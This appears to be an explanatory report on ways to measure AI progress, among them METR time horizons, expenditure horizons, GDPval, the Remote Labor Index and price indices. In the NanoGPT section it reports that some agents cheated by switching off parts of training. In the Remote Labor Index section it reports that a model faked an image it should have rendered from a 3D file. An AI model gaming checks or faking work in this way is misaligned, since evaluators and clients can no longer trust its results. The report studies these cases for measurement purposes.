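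In January, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That raises the implied yearly gain from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The new figure is barely within the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days. According to METR, most of the change in the estimated horizons came from the new tasks and from random noise between runs.

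The longest horizons soon exceeded what the larger set could reliably measure as well. In January 2026 AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes as its example. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast that month that the best horizon at year's end would be about 24 hours. By March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally, because the set has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

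METR replaced the chart in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new set has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models lagged on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

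### What it costs to reach a horizon

Kwa and colleagues gave each agent enough tokens for its success rate to stop rising, so a horizon leaves out what the agent cost to run. The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether the cost of reaching each horizon is rising too. If it is, part of the growth in horizons comes from spending more on each task.

Suppose an agent with a two-hour horizon costs $10 a run, and its successor, with a four-hour horizon, costs $40. Each succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so a finished task costs $20 with the first and $80 with the second. A person paid $100 an hour would cost $200 and $400 for the same tasks, so the agent's cost has risen from 10% of the person's to 20%. If both trends continued until the horizon had grown 16-fold, to 32 hours, a finished task of that length would cost $5,120 with the agent and $3,200 with a person.

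METR quotes a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that any fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper over time, while reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive. So Ord's concern can be justified even though the price of AI services is falling. An evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute also suggests that budgets matter. The institute capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, they succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

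### Score as a function of spending

In July 2026 METR described a way to include cost in the measure, the *expenditure-score curve*, which shows how well an agent or a person does on a task for each amount of money, tokens or time spent. METR usually draws the agent's curve rising quickly and then flattening, while the person's keeps climbing. It calls this a tortoise-and-hare pattern, because agents score higher than people at low budgets but lower at high ones.

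Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and the score is the percentage gain in speed. Two agents, M and N, and a skilled person get these results, and the agents make no further gains after spending $3,000.

| Spent | Agent M | Agent N | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| $2,000 | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| $3,000 | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| $5,000 | 3% | 6% | 10% |

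Evaluations usually report *score at fixed expenditure*. M is twice as good as N at $100 but half as good at $3,000. The evaluator has to pick the budget, and a comparison at $3,000 is no use to a customer who would never spend that much on this program. The choice matters less when scores level off at a low budget, because any reasonable budget then gives the same scores.

*Expenditure at fixed score* is the reverse measure, the amount an agent must spend to reach a target. M needs $100 for a 2% gain, and N needs more. A 4% gain takes N $1,000, and M can't reach it at any price. The two-task example at the start of the report used this kind of measure, with each task's target fixed in advance.

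The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. M's horizon is $1,500, since a person needs $1,500 to get a 3% gain, and N's is $3,000. Because the person's curve determines the budget, neither an evaluator nor a customer has to decide how much spending is reasonable, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a measure that doesn't depend on demand.

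An agent with twice the expenditure horizon isn't necessarily worth twice as much. M saves $900 by spending $100 on work that would cost $1,000 if a person did it. N's largest saving in the table is $1,000, from spending $1,000 on work that would cost $2,000 if a person did it. A customer who needs only modest gains would hardly notice the difference between M and N.

### The NanoGPT study

Cunningham and three colleagues at METR first applied the expenditure horizon to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the researchers estimated the cost of this progress by interviewing two of the most active contributors and by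 having an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. METR calls that figure very uncertain.

The researchers then gave AI agents the version of the program that held the record in March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000 a run. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Some agents tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished.

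The agents started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, when further gains were hard to find. A study that started from the 2024 version might have found longer horizons, though the agents might also have known the published improvements. The results are also weak evidence about the best current agents, since METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or their successors. The method is more lasting than the results, because it counts human labour, computing and the cost of the agent in one currency.

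### When AI beats people at every budget

Human-based units work only while people are still a useful comparison. If N's curve in the table were above the person's at every budget, the two would never cross, and N would have no finite expenditure horizon. Two such agents would look the same on this measure, even if one were far better than the other.

Time horizons have a similar problem with tasks that no person has completed. An OpenAI model solved the Erdős unit-distance problem, a central question in discrete geometry, and METR cites the company's figures on how the model's chance of success rises with more computing power. To place that problem on a scale of human hours, an evaluator would have to guess how long a person would have needed, and no one could check the guess.

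One of METR's measures remains useful. It divides the cost for a person to reach a given score by the cost for the agent to reach it. If a person needs $200 for work that an agent does for $2, the ratio is 100, and it rises to 200 when the agent's cost halves. But the ratio can change with the score. If reaching a higher score on the same work costs $1,000 for a person and $50 for the agent, the ratio there is only 20, and the evaluator must again decide which score matters.

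Researchers can also measure how much human time a better AI saves the people who use it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This comparison works even if a person working alone can't compete with an AI, as long as the person's hours still affect the result. The study was a pilot on a single task, and the gain might be larger or smaller on others.

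### Whose hours, and on which tasks

Human time is weakly independent of demand, since timing a person doesn't require sales figures or surveys. It would be strongly independent only if the same time horizon applied to every customer's work, but METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours for code and half an hour for legal work. The geometric mean is two hours with equal weights, about six hours for a software firm that gives code 90% of the weight, and about 40 minutes for a law office that gives code 10%. METR's published horizons come mostly from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so their weighting is closer to the software firm's.

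This problem affects the growth rate less than the horizon itself. If both horizons double every four months, so do all three averages. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels, so a doubling time may hold for many customers even when a horizon in hours does not. The rates do differ, however. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled in about 70 days, against 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that the benchmark's human time estimates were too low for easy tasks.

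Horizons also depend on whose time is measured. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. A fix that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could count as a task of anywhere from under two hours to six hours. Because the ratio varies, switching from one group to the other changes which tasks count as hard, rather than just scaling all the times equally. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new employee or freelancer.

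The reliability a customer needs matters too. The 80% horizons in Kwa and colleagues' study were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Their formula also gave each agent its own slope, so the ranking of agents could change with the level of reliability. One agent might have the longer horizon at 50% and another at 80%, and a customer for whom failures are expensive should choose the second. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with one slope for all agents predicted new results better on 11 of 12 measures. If that version is right, the ranking is the same at every level of reliability.

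### What makes a long task hard

Human time is a good unit for AI progress only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This isn't always true. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes with pen and paper but takes a computer no noticeable time. The link is fairly strong in METR's task set, where the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in AI models' average success rates across tasks.

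Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are 10-fold gains. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the rapid growth that followed may reflect the flat part of the curve. The researchers don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they show that multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always take the same gain in ability.

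Longer tasks also tend to have other features that METR's tasks mostly lack. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived that the results give almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks can be marked automatically, few penalize mistakes, and none involve working with other agents. Witkin's other main complaint is that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers.

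METR concedes much of the first point. Kwa and colleagues listed these differences themselves, and found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. In January 2026 METR published a note by Thomas Kwa that responds to misinterpretations of the time horizon and explains its limits. METR defends the trend on the grounds that performance on messier and cleaner tasks improved at similar rates. That is good but limited evidence, because both groups came from the same set of automatically marked tasks.

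The timing problem would matter little if the error were constant. Kwa and colleagues point out that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to agents that complete tasks lasting days or weeks within a decade. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or a delay of less than two years at the 207-day rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Suppose METR's testers took twice as long as a real expert on one-minute tasks and ten times as long on eight-hour tasks. A measured rise from one minute to eight hours would then be a rise from 30 seconds to 48 minutes in expert time, and the true doubling time would be about a third longer than METR's.

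OpenAI's internal records give a partial check on real work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The horizon on this work was therefore no more than a few hours in October, eight months after METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

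Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. By Naam's account, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart. The trend is less clear at lower success rates. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does between OpenAI's two groups of tasks, the rises since March imply that the 50% horizon doubled every three to four months. That is at least as fast as METR's trend since 2023, although the horizon itself is much shorter.

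### From hours to money

How long a task takes people depends partly on demand, because people become fast at the work that others pay them to practise. Programmers finish tasks quickly partly because a large market has given them training, libraries and tools. If few people had ever wanted software, METR's tasks would take a person longer, and the same AI agent would have a longer horizon.

Demand has a much more direct effect when evaluators convert hours into money, as they must to compare a person's work with the cost of running an agent. Suppose an AI agent saves an hour of coding for a programmer who earns $100 an hour and an hour of research for a lawyer who earns $300. In hours the two gains are equal, but in dollars the legal gain counts three times as much. If rising demand for lawyers pushes their wage to $600, the legal gain counts six times as much as the coding gain, although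 the agent is no better at law.

The expenditure horizon has the same dependence. In the table of M and N, doubling the person's wage halves what each dollar of human work achieves, so M's horizon rises from $1,500 to $3,000 and N's from $3,000 to $6,000. In the NanoGPT study, a wage of $300 an hour instead of $150 would raise the human cost of each 1% gain from about $2,400 to $4,800. Agents with a horizon above zero would then have a longer one without having improved the program any further.

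## The case for weighting tasks by use and spending

The expenditure horizon reflects demand through wages, without anyone having to ask customers what they buy. Some economists would rather include demand explicitly. They think AI has progressed to the extent that it has become better at what people use it for, so an index should weight each task by how much people use AI for it or would pay for it.

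### Baskets from different years

Writing on Marginal Revolution in July 2025, Tyler Cowen proposed treating the uses of AI as a consumption basket, like the one behind a cost-of-living index. He strongly suspected that a basket of everyday uses would show much faster progress since late 2022 than tests of hard problems do, but much slower progress in the future. Many everyday answers are already so good that they can hardly improve. For instance, once a model gives correct legal advice, a stronger model has little to add.

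Both predictions apply to how people used AI in 2025. Cowen points out that baskets change, and that old and new baskets can give different rates of progress, as they do in the Laspeyres and Paasche indices. Researchers could also estimate how people will use AI in five years and track progress on those uses, which Cowen admits is more speculative.

Suppose AI answered 50% of everyday questions well in 2022 and 95% in 2025, and will answer all of them well in 2028. Over the same years, its success rate on research problems goes from 0% to 10% to 60%. Three baskets then give these gains in the average success rate:

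| Basket | Weight on everyday questions | Weight on research problems | Gain 2022–2025 | Gain 2025–2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in 2022 | 100% | 0% | 45 points | 5 points |
| Uses in 2025 | 90% | 10% | 41.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Expected uses in 2028 | 40% | 60% | 24 points | 32 points |

Progress slows to less than a quarter of its earlier pace with the 2025 basket but speeds up by a third with the 2028 basket. Cowen expects the gap between everyday measures and hard-problem measures to widen if people's uses don't change much, because performance on everyday uses will approach its ceiling while someone can always write a new set of very hard problems.

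Tests at Epoch AI suggest that high benchmark scores don't guarantee usefulness. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that the institute's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of people. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness partly to benchmarks that cover only what evaluators can easily grade, and partly to developers who train models for the test. Testing models on the work itself would be a better way to measure how useful AI has become.

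### Where the weights come from

Ideally, each task's weight would be its share of spending, but nobody records what people use AI for in that much detail. Evaluators use substitutes, such as wages, the prices of finished projects, and surveys of what workers do.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes separate indices for six fields. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that each index weights abilities by how often they come up in the field's real tasks. The weights draw on a classification of work activities like O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Two of the indices have these weights:

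| Ability | Legal Index | Strategy & Ops Index |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 30% | 25% |
| Multi-step office projects | 25% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 15% | 0% |
| Not inventing facts or sources | 15% | 5% |
| Reading long documents | 10% | 5% |
| Using business software | 5% | 35% |

If a model improves by ten points at using business software and at nothing else, it gains 3.5 points on the Strategy & Ops Index and half a point on the Legal Index. A law firm and a marketing department can therefore look up different figures for the same model. But how often people do a task is only a rough guide to its value. Lawyers may read contracts every day and still earn most of their fees from a few difficult arguments.

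OpenAI's GDPval uses wages as well. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built it in four steps:

1. They kept the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP).
2. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those that are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60% of the work needs only a computer. The 44 occupations they chose earn $3 trillion a year in total.
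3. They hired professionals, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks from their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.
4. They gave each task a dollar value by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage.

Wages determine which occupations get into GDPval, but not how much each one counts. Every occupation has 30 tasks in the full set of 1,320, so a simple average gives each occupation the same weight, however many people work in it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the economic value of AI output with the energy used to produce it, reweights GDPval by giving each sector its share of GDP and dividing that share among the sector's occupations by employment. It leaves wages out of the weights because they already enter the dollar value of each task, and using them twice would give highly paid work extra weight.

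To score a model, experts compare its work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In 2025 they judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's results to be at least as good as the professional's. Models have improved a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* now compares models with one another and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the ECI record, has 1830. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so these four models may be equally good.

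The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 1866 would win about 82% of comparisons with it. The rating doesn't show how often the best model would beat a firm's own staff, which is what the 2025 figure measured.

GDPval also covers only part of the work in its 44 occupations. Its instructions contain all the necessary information, whereas people at work often have to work out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work, tasks that require talking to others, and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and similar tests to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

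### Work that clients have paid for

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from sales instead of job descriptions. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and added a few projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240. The projects include architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median cost was $200, and the median time the freelancer spent was 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's original instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

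The index has several summary figures, and they weight the projects differently. Suppose there are only three projects, and an agent fails the most expensive one:

| Project | Freelancer's price | Agent's cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $5 | 95% |
| Data analysis | $200 | $20 | 90% |
| Animated film | $1,700 | Fails | 0% |

The *automation rate*, the share of projects that the agent completes, is 67%. *Dollars earned* is the total price of those projects, here $300 out of $2,000, or 15%. Mazeika and colleagues also define *autoflation*, the fall in the cost of the whole bundle when the client buys each project from the cheapest supplier who can do it. The bundle now costs $5 + $20 + $1,700 = $1,725, so autoflation is 14%. The average saving per project, also defined on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, is 62%. Clients who spend most of their money on films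 would find their own savings much closer to 14% than to 62%.

Autoflation is a Laspeyres price index that includes a human supplier, so when AI first becomes able to do a task, the task's price falls from what the freelancer charged rather than from infinity. The method only works for projects that a person can do and someone has paid for.

The best automation rate was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025. By July 2026, Scale Labs listed GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer agents also had better software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized their work until the second agent was satisfied. The budget rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for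 Fable 5.

People have to do the judging, which makes the index slow and expensive to update. The center built an automated judge, tuned it on older models and tried it on new ones. It put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, more than twice theirs. The judge ranked the models well but greatly exaggerated progress. One reason is that judging a project requires much of the same skill as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it should have rendered from its own 3D model, and a judge can detect this only by opening the 3D file in the right program.

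The results are also evidence against using human time as a general measure of difficulty. The center found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, so it could not calculate a meaningful time horizon. Transcribing music can be quick for a professional but is still too hard for AI, while current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon may work well for software but fail for the wider range of paid work.

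### The price of a given ability

AI services have prices, so an economist can also measure progress as the fall in what customers pay. This is difficult because the product keeps changing. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens all year, and in June a much better one enters at the same price. A *matched-model* index tracks the price of each model from month to month. It shows no change because neither price has moved, even though customers can now get a better model for the same money.

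A *hedonic* index estimates how much the market charges for extra quality and uses that to track the price of constant quality. For AI models, the equation is:

log price = α + β × capability + δ for the month

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the change in δ from month to month is the price change for models of equal capability.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores by a method similar to the ECI's. From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model prices fell by about 7% a year, while the hedonic index, which adjusts for capability, fell by about 40% a year, with an interval of 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so rising capability accounts for the whole hedonic fall. A model one standard deviation more capable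 typically cost about 75% more, so the index treats a new model with that much more capability at the same price as a 43% price cut.

Most of the fall came when new models entered the market. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. An earlier version of the paper, from August, estimated a faster decline of about 52% a year. Zhu then found that the last month of prices in that version came from a different source, and left it out of the revised version.

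Zhu's main index counts every listing equally, regardless of how many users it has, so it doesn't yet measure demand. Public data don't show spending over the whole period. For 56 models with 2025 usage records from the marketplace OpenRouter, prices fell by 86% a year with equal weights and by 95% when Zhu weighted models by the tokens customers used. The difference may mean that customers moved towards models that offered more for the money, but the two estimates have wide, overlapping intervals, and the sample is too small to correct the main index.

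Benchmarks also determine what counts as capability. Zhu identified six benchmarks that newer models may have seen in training and estimated the scale again without them. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models did. The hedonic method, one of Zhu's three, puts a price on those distances, so its estimate of the yearly price decline dropped from 59% to 32%.

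Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, doubt that hedonic methods suit AI at all. These methods need a stable list of product features, such as a computer's speed and memory, but AI often improves in jumps that no list captures. Bontadini and colleagues instead propose pricing a unit of productive AI output, whichever part of the technology made it cheaper. In a preliminary test on 21 models released from March 2023 to March 2026, they divided each model's token price by its ECI score. Token prices fell by 24.5% a year, while the adjusted price fell by 38.5% a year.

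Dividing price by ECI score gives a result that depends on the ECI's arbitrary zero point. If two models cost the same and score 130 and 150, the second model's price per point is 13% lower. If the zero point moves up by 100, the scores become 30 and 50, and the second model's price per point is 40% lower. Zhu's regression avoids this problem because its monthly price changes stay the same when the zero point moves.

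Bontadini and colleagues suggest the completed task as a better unit for agents that do whole jobs. Salesforce, for example, charges a fixed rate per completed conversation for its Agentforce customer-service agents. Statisticians could track the price of a completed task and adjust it for the share of real tasks that agents finish without help. That would come closer to what customers buy, because a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task if it needs ten times as many of them. Zhu tried to estimate the price per completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen, because the available token counts came from a single summer.

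A simpler approach is to fix a benchmark score and track the cost of reaching it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price, so the cost includes any long chains of reasoning. From 2024 to 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models with the best combinations of price and performance.

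On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost of reaching a given score fell 1.7-fold a year at the lowest level of performance and 31-fold at the highest. For a customer who spends 90% of the budget on work at the lowest level and the rest at the highest, the average fall would be 2.3-fold a year, and with the opposite budget it would be 23-fold. So even an index of prices for fixed ability needs weights based on which abilities people buy.

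Many customers also don't keep buying the same level of performance. Someone who always wants the best model may pay as much as before, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. They benefit from better results rather than lower bills.

### Shares before and after adoption

The price data show customers moving towards whatever improves most, so the date of a usage survey matters. Cunningham quantified this by calculating how much more people get done when AI makes them β times as fast at tasks that take a share s of their time. As described earlier, a five-fold speed-up on 10% of the day gives a gain of between 8.7%, if tasks can't replace one another at all, and 400%, if they can do so fully.

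Cases in between depend on the *elasticity of substitution*, ε, which measures how readily people move time from slower to faster tasks. If s is the share before adoption and people divide their time to get the most done, then:

new output / old output = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 / (ε − 1))

With an ε of 2, a five-fold speed-up on 10% of the day gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, or 40% more output. The faster tasks now contribute 0.5 of the 1.4, so they take up 36% of the person's time. A survey would therefore put their share at 10% before adoption and 36% afterwards.

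A researcher who finds a 10% share after adoption is therefore looking at a different person. With the same ε, that person must have spent only about 2% of the day on those tasks before, and the gain is 8.7%. Cunningham calculates both cases for several values of ε:

| How easily tasks replace one another | Gain if the 10% share is from before adoption | Gain if the 10% share is from after adoption |
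|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ε = 0) | 8.7% | 40% |
| With difficulty (ε = 0.5) | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| Time shares stay constant (ε = 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Easily (ε = 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

When tasks replace one another easily, people spend more time on whatever has become faster. The share of time spent on the faster tasks after adoption then includes work that was hardly worth doing at the old speed, so a 10% share implies only a small gain. When tasks don't replace one another, people finish the faster ones sooner and spend the saved time on the rest. A 10% share after adoption may then have been 36% before, which implies a large gain.

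Researchers who know both the old and new shares can calculate ε instead of guessing it. In the example where ε is 2, the ratio of time on faster tasks to time on other tasks rose from 0.11 to 0.56, a factor of five. That factor equals β^(ε − 1), and β is also five, so ε must be 2. A geometric mean that uses only the old share would give a gain of 17.5%, and one that uses only the new share would give 78%. The Törnqvist index averages the two shares and gives 44%, close to the true 40%.

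The method assumes that ε is the same at every speed. Cunningham doubts this for very large speed-ups and would prefer to trace the whole demand curve, meaning how much time people would spend on a task at each speed.

Published estimates often don't settle these points. By Cunningham's account, Anthropic estimated in 2025 that people use Claude for about 25% of tasks and finish those tasks in 80% less time, for a total saving of about 20%. If those tasks took 25% of people's time before adoption, the formula implies 25% more output when people need their tasks in fixed proportions, 50% when time shares stay constant and 100% when ε is 2. Cunningham guesses that people are using Claude for many things they wouldn't otherwise do. If so, the 25% is a share measured after adoption, and the gain would be much smaller.

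Cunningham gives the example of someone who spends five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would take eight hours without it. If the work is counted in human hours, this person does 16 hours of it in an eight-hour day. But if they spent the same share of their time on reviews before ChatGPT, their output has risen by only about 5%.

### What demand weights leave out

Weighting tasks by current use leaves out abilities that people haven't started using. In the example of the three baskets, research problems had no weight in 2022 because AI couldn't solve them. An index that kept the 2022 basket would have missed the most important change of the following six years.

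GDPval and the Remote Labor Index partly answer this objection because their weights come from what people pay other people to do, so work counts before any AI can do it. When the Remote Labor Index began, the best agent failed 97.5% of its freelance projects. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that tests like these can give early warning, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy and usage data will lag in the same way. Cowen's basket of expected future uses goes further, but its accuracy depends on how well we can forecast what people will want.

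Demand weights don't help measure abilities that nobody wants to buy. A model's improvement at evading the people who monitor it may matter greatly for safety but have no weight in any consumption basket. An economist can accept this and still defend demand weights for measuring usefulness, but a government that wants to limit dangerous abilities would have to track them separately.

Critics also object that new buying habits alone can move a demand-weighted index, as with the law office that turns to software. Defenders can reply that the office benefits more from the new system once it buys more code, and that an index of benefits should reflect this. Presenting the whole rise as technical progress would still be a mistake.

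Holding the basket of tasks fixed excludes changes in taste. The Remote Labor Index always uses the same projects and the freelancers' original prices, so its autoflation figure changes only when agents get better or cheaper. But a fixed basket becomes outdated, and the *Joules-to-GDP* analysis recommends recalculating its results as wages, employment and ways of working change. Statistical agencies face the same choice between fixed and updated baskets when they measure consumer prices. Publishing AI's gain on each task beside the weights would let readers apply the weights they prefer. Weighting by willingness to pay gives rich customers more influence, so some people would weight tasks by welfare instead.

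New tasks are the hardest to include. O*NET lists what people already do at work, and freelance websites list what clients already order, so both miss tasks that become worth doing only because AI makes them cheap. Cunningham thinks language models have mostly made such tasks worth doing so far, and compares this to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota instead of making every car cheaper.

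The standard treatment of new goods requires a reservation price, and Cunningham suggests ways to estimate one. Researchers could ask people which tasks they would still do without AI. They could also make each AI task take longer, for example by adding a tedious puzzle, and see which tasks people give up. Suppose the person with the literature reviews drops them when they take 30 minutes a day instead of five. The reviews are then worth less than 30 minutes of that person's time. Weighting them by the eight hours they would take without AI would overstate their value more than 16-fold.

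## The case against any single number

Weighting tasks by spending produces a different figure for each group of buyers. A scale such as the ECI avoids this, but its units are hard to interpret. Some critics conclude that nobody should sum up AI progress in one number. They agree that newer models are better, but doubt that anyone can say by how much.

### From a score to an ability

Gregory Lewis makes this argument at length in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A score has to measure its target, and the target has to stand in for what we care about. For example, a maths test measures how well students answer certain questions, and we use the result to judge how good they are at maths.

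The order of the students usually survives both steps. If one student gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, even if the test is poor. Working out how much better requires much tighter links between scores and ability. Hardly anyone would say that the first student is 50% better at maths, or that the difference in ability between students who score 6 and 4 is twice the difference between students who score 4 and 3.

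Running ability is unusually easy to measure with a single number. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a sprint time measures speed almost directly. Football is more typical. Fast players have an advantage, but footballing ability isn't proportional to speed, and nobody has a good unit for vision or ball control. The greatest players do only slightly better than other professionals on physical tests, but they win and earn many times as much. How much better Zinedine Zidane was than an average professional therefore depends on which measure we use.

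### Percentages, Elo ratings and the ECI

The same score can mean different things for different tasks. An autopilot that makes the right move 99% of the time is about as useless as one that manages 90%, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. For an AI that searches for scientific breakthroughs, going from 0% to 1% could matter more than all later gains. Scores also rise more slowly as a benchmark saturates, even if AI progress hasn't slowed.

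Elo ratings do have a real unit. Leaving aside draws, a chess player who is 100 points ahead wins about 64% of games, whether both players are beginners or masters. The ratings are based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength such that doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. The same idea applies to a benchmark if we treat each question as an opponent. An AI model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, and one that answers a third has odds of 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong.

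Lewis accepts that this is a proper scale for answering questions, but denies that it measures ability in the subject. In chess the two are nearly the same, since being good at chess mostly means winning, but most work has no opponent. A model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but few people would say it is 1,000 times better at coding.

The size of an Elo gap also depends on who judges. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect a 1% difference will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can detect only a 50% difference will often hire Bob. Ratings calculated from these decisions would put Alice far ahead with the first employer and barely ahead with the second. Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over the reference model on GDPval-AA likewise depends partly on how well the judge can tell good work from slightly better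 work.

The ECI's units come from the S-shaped curve that turns benchmark scores into capability points, but the data don't settle which curve to use. Ho and colleagues found that this curve and a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fit almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. But they measure gaps differently. If a model's score on one benchmark goes from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, the straight line gives two equal steps, while the S-shaped curve makes the second step about 60% larger.

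Lewis thinks this matters little for the broad trend, because the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. The more serious problem is that the ECI assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, and the ECI can't distinguish faster AI progress from a change in the tests. The stricter Rasch model requires every benchmark to have the same slope. Each point then always means the same change in the odds of a right answer, but the scale still measures only how well models answer test questions.

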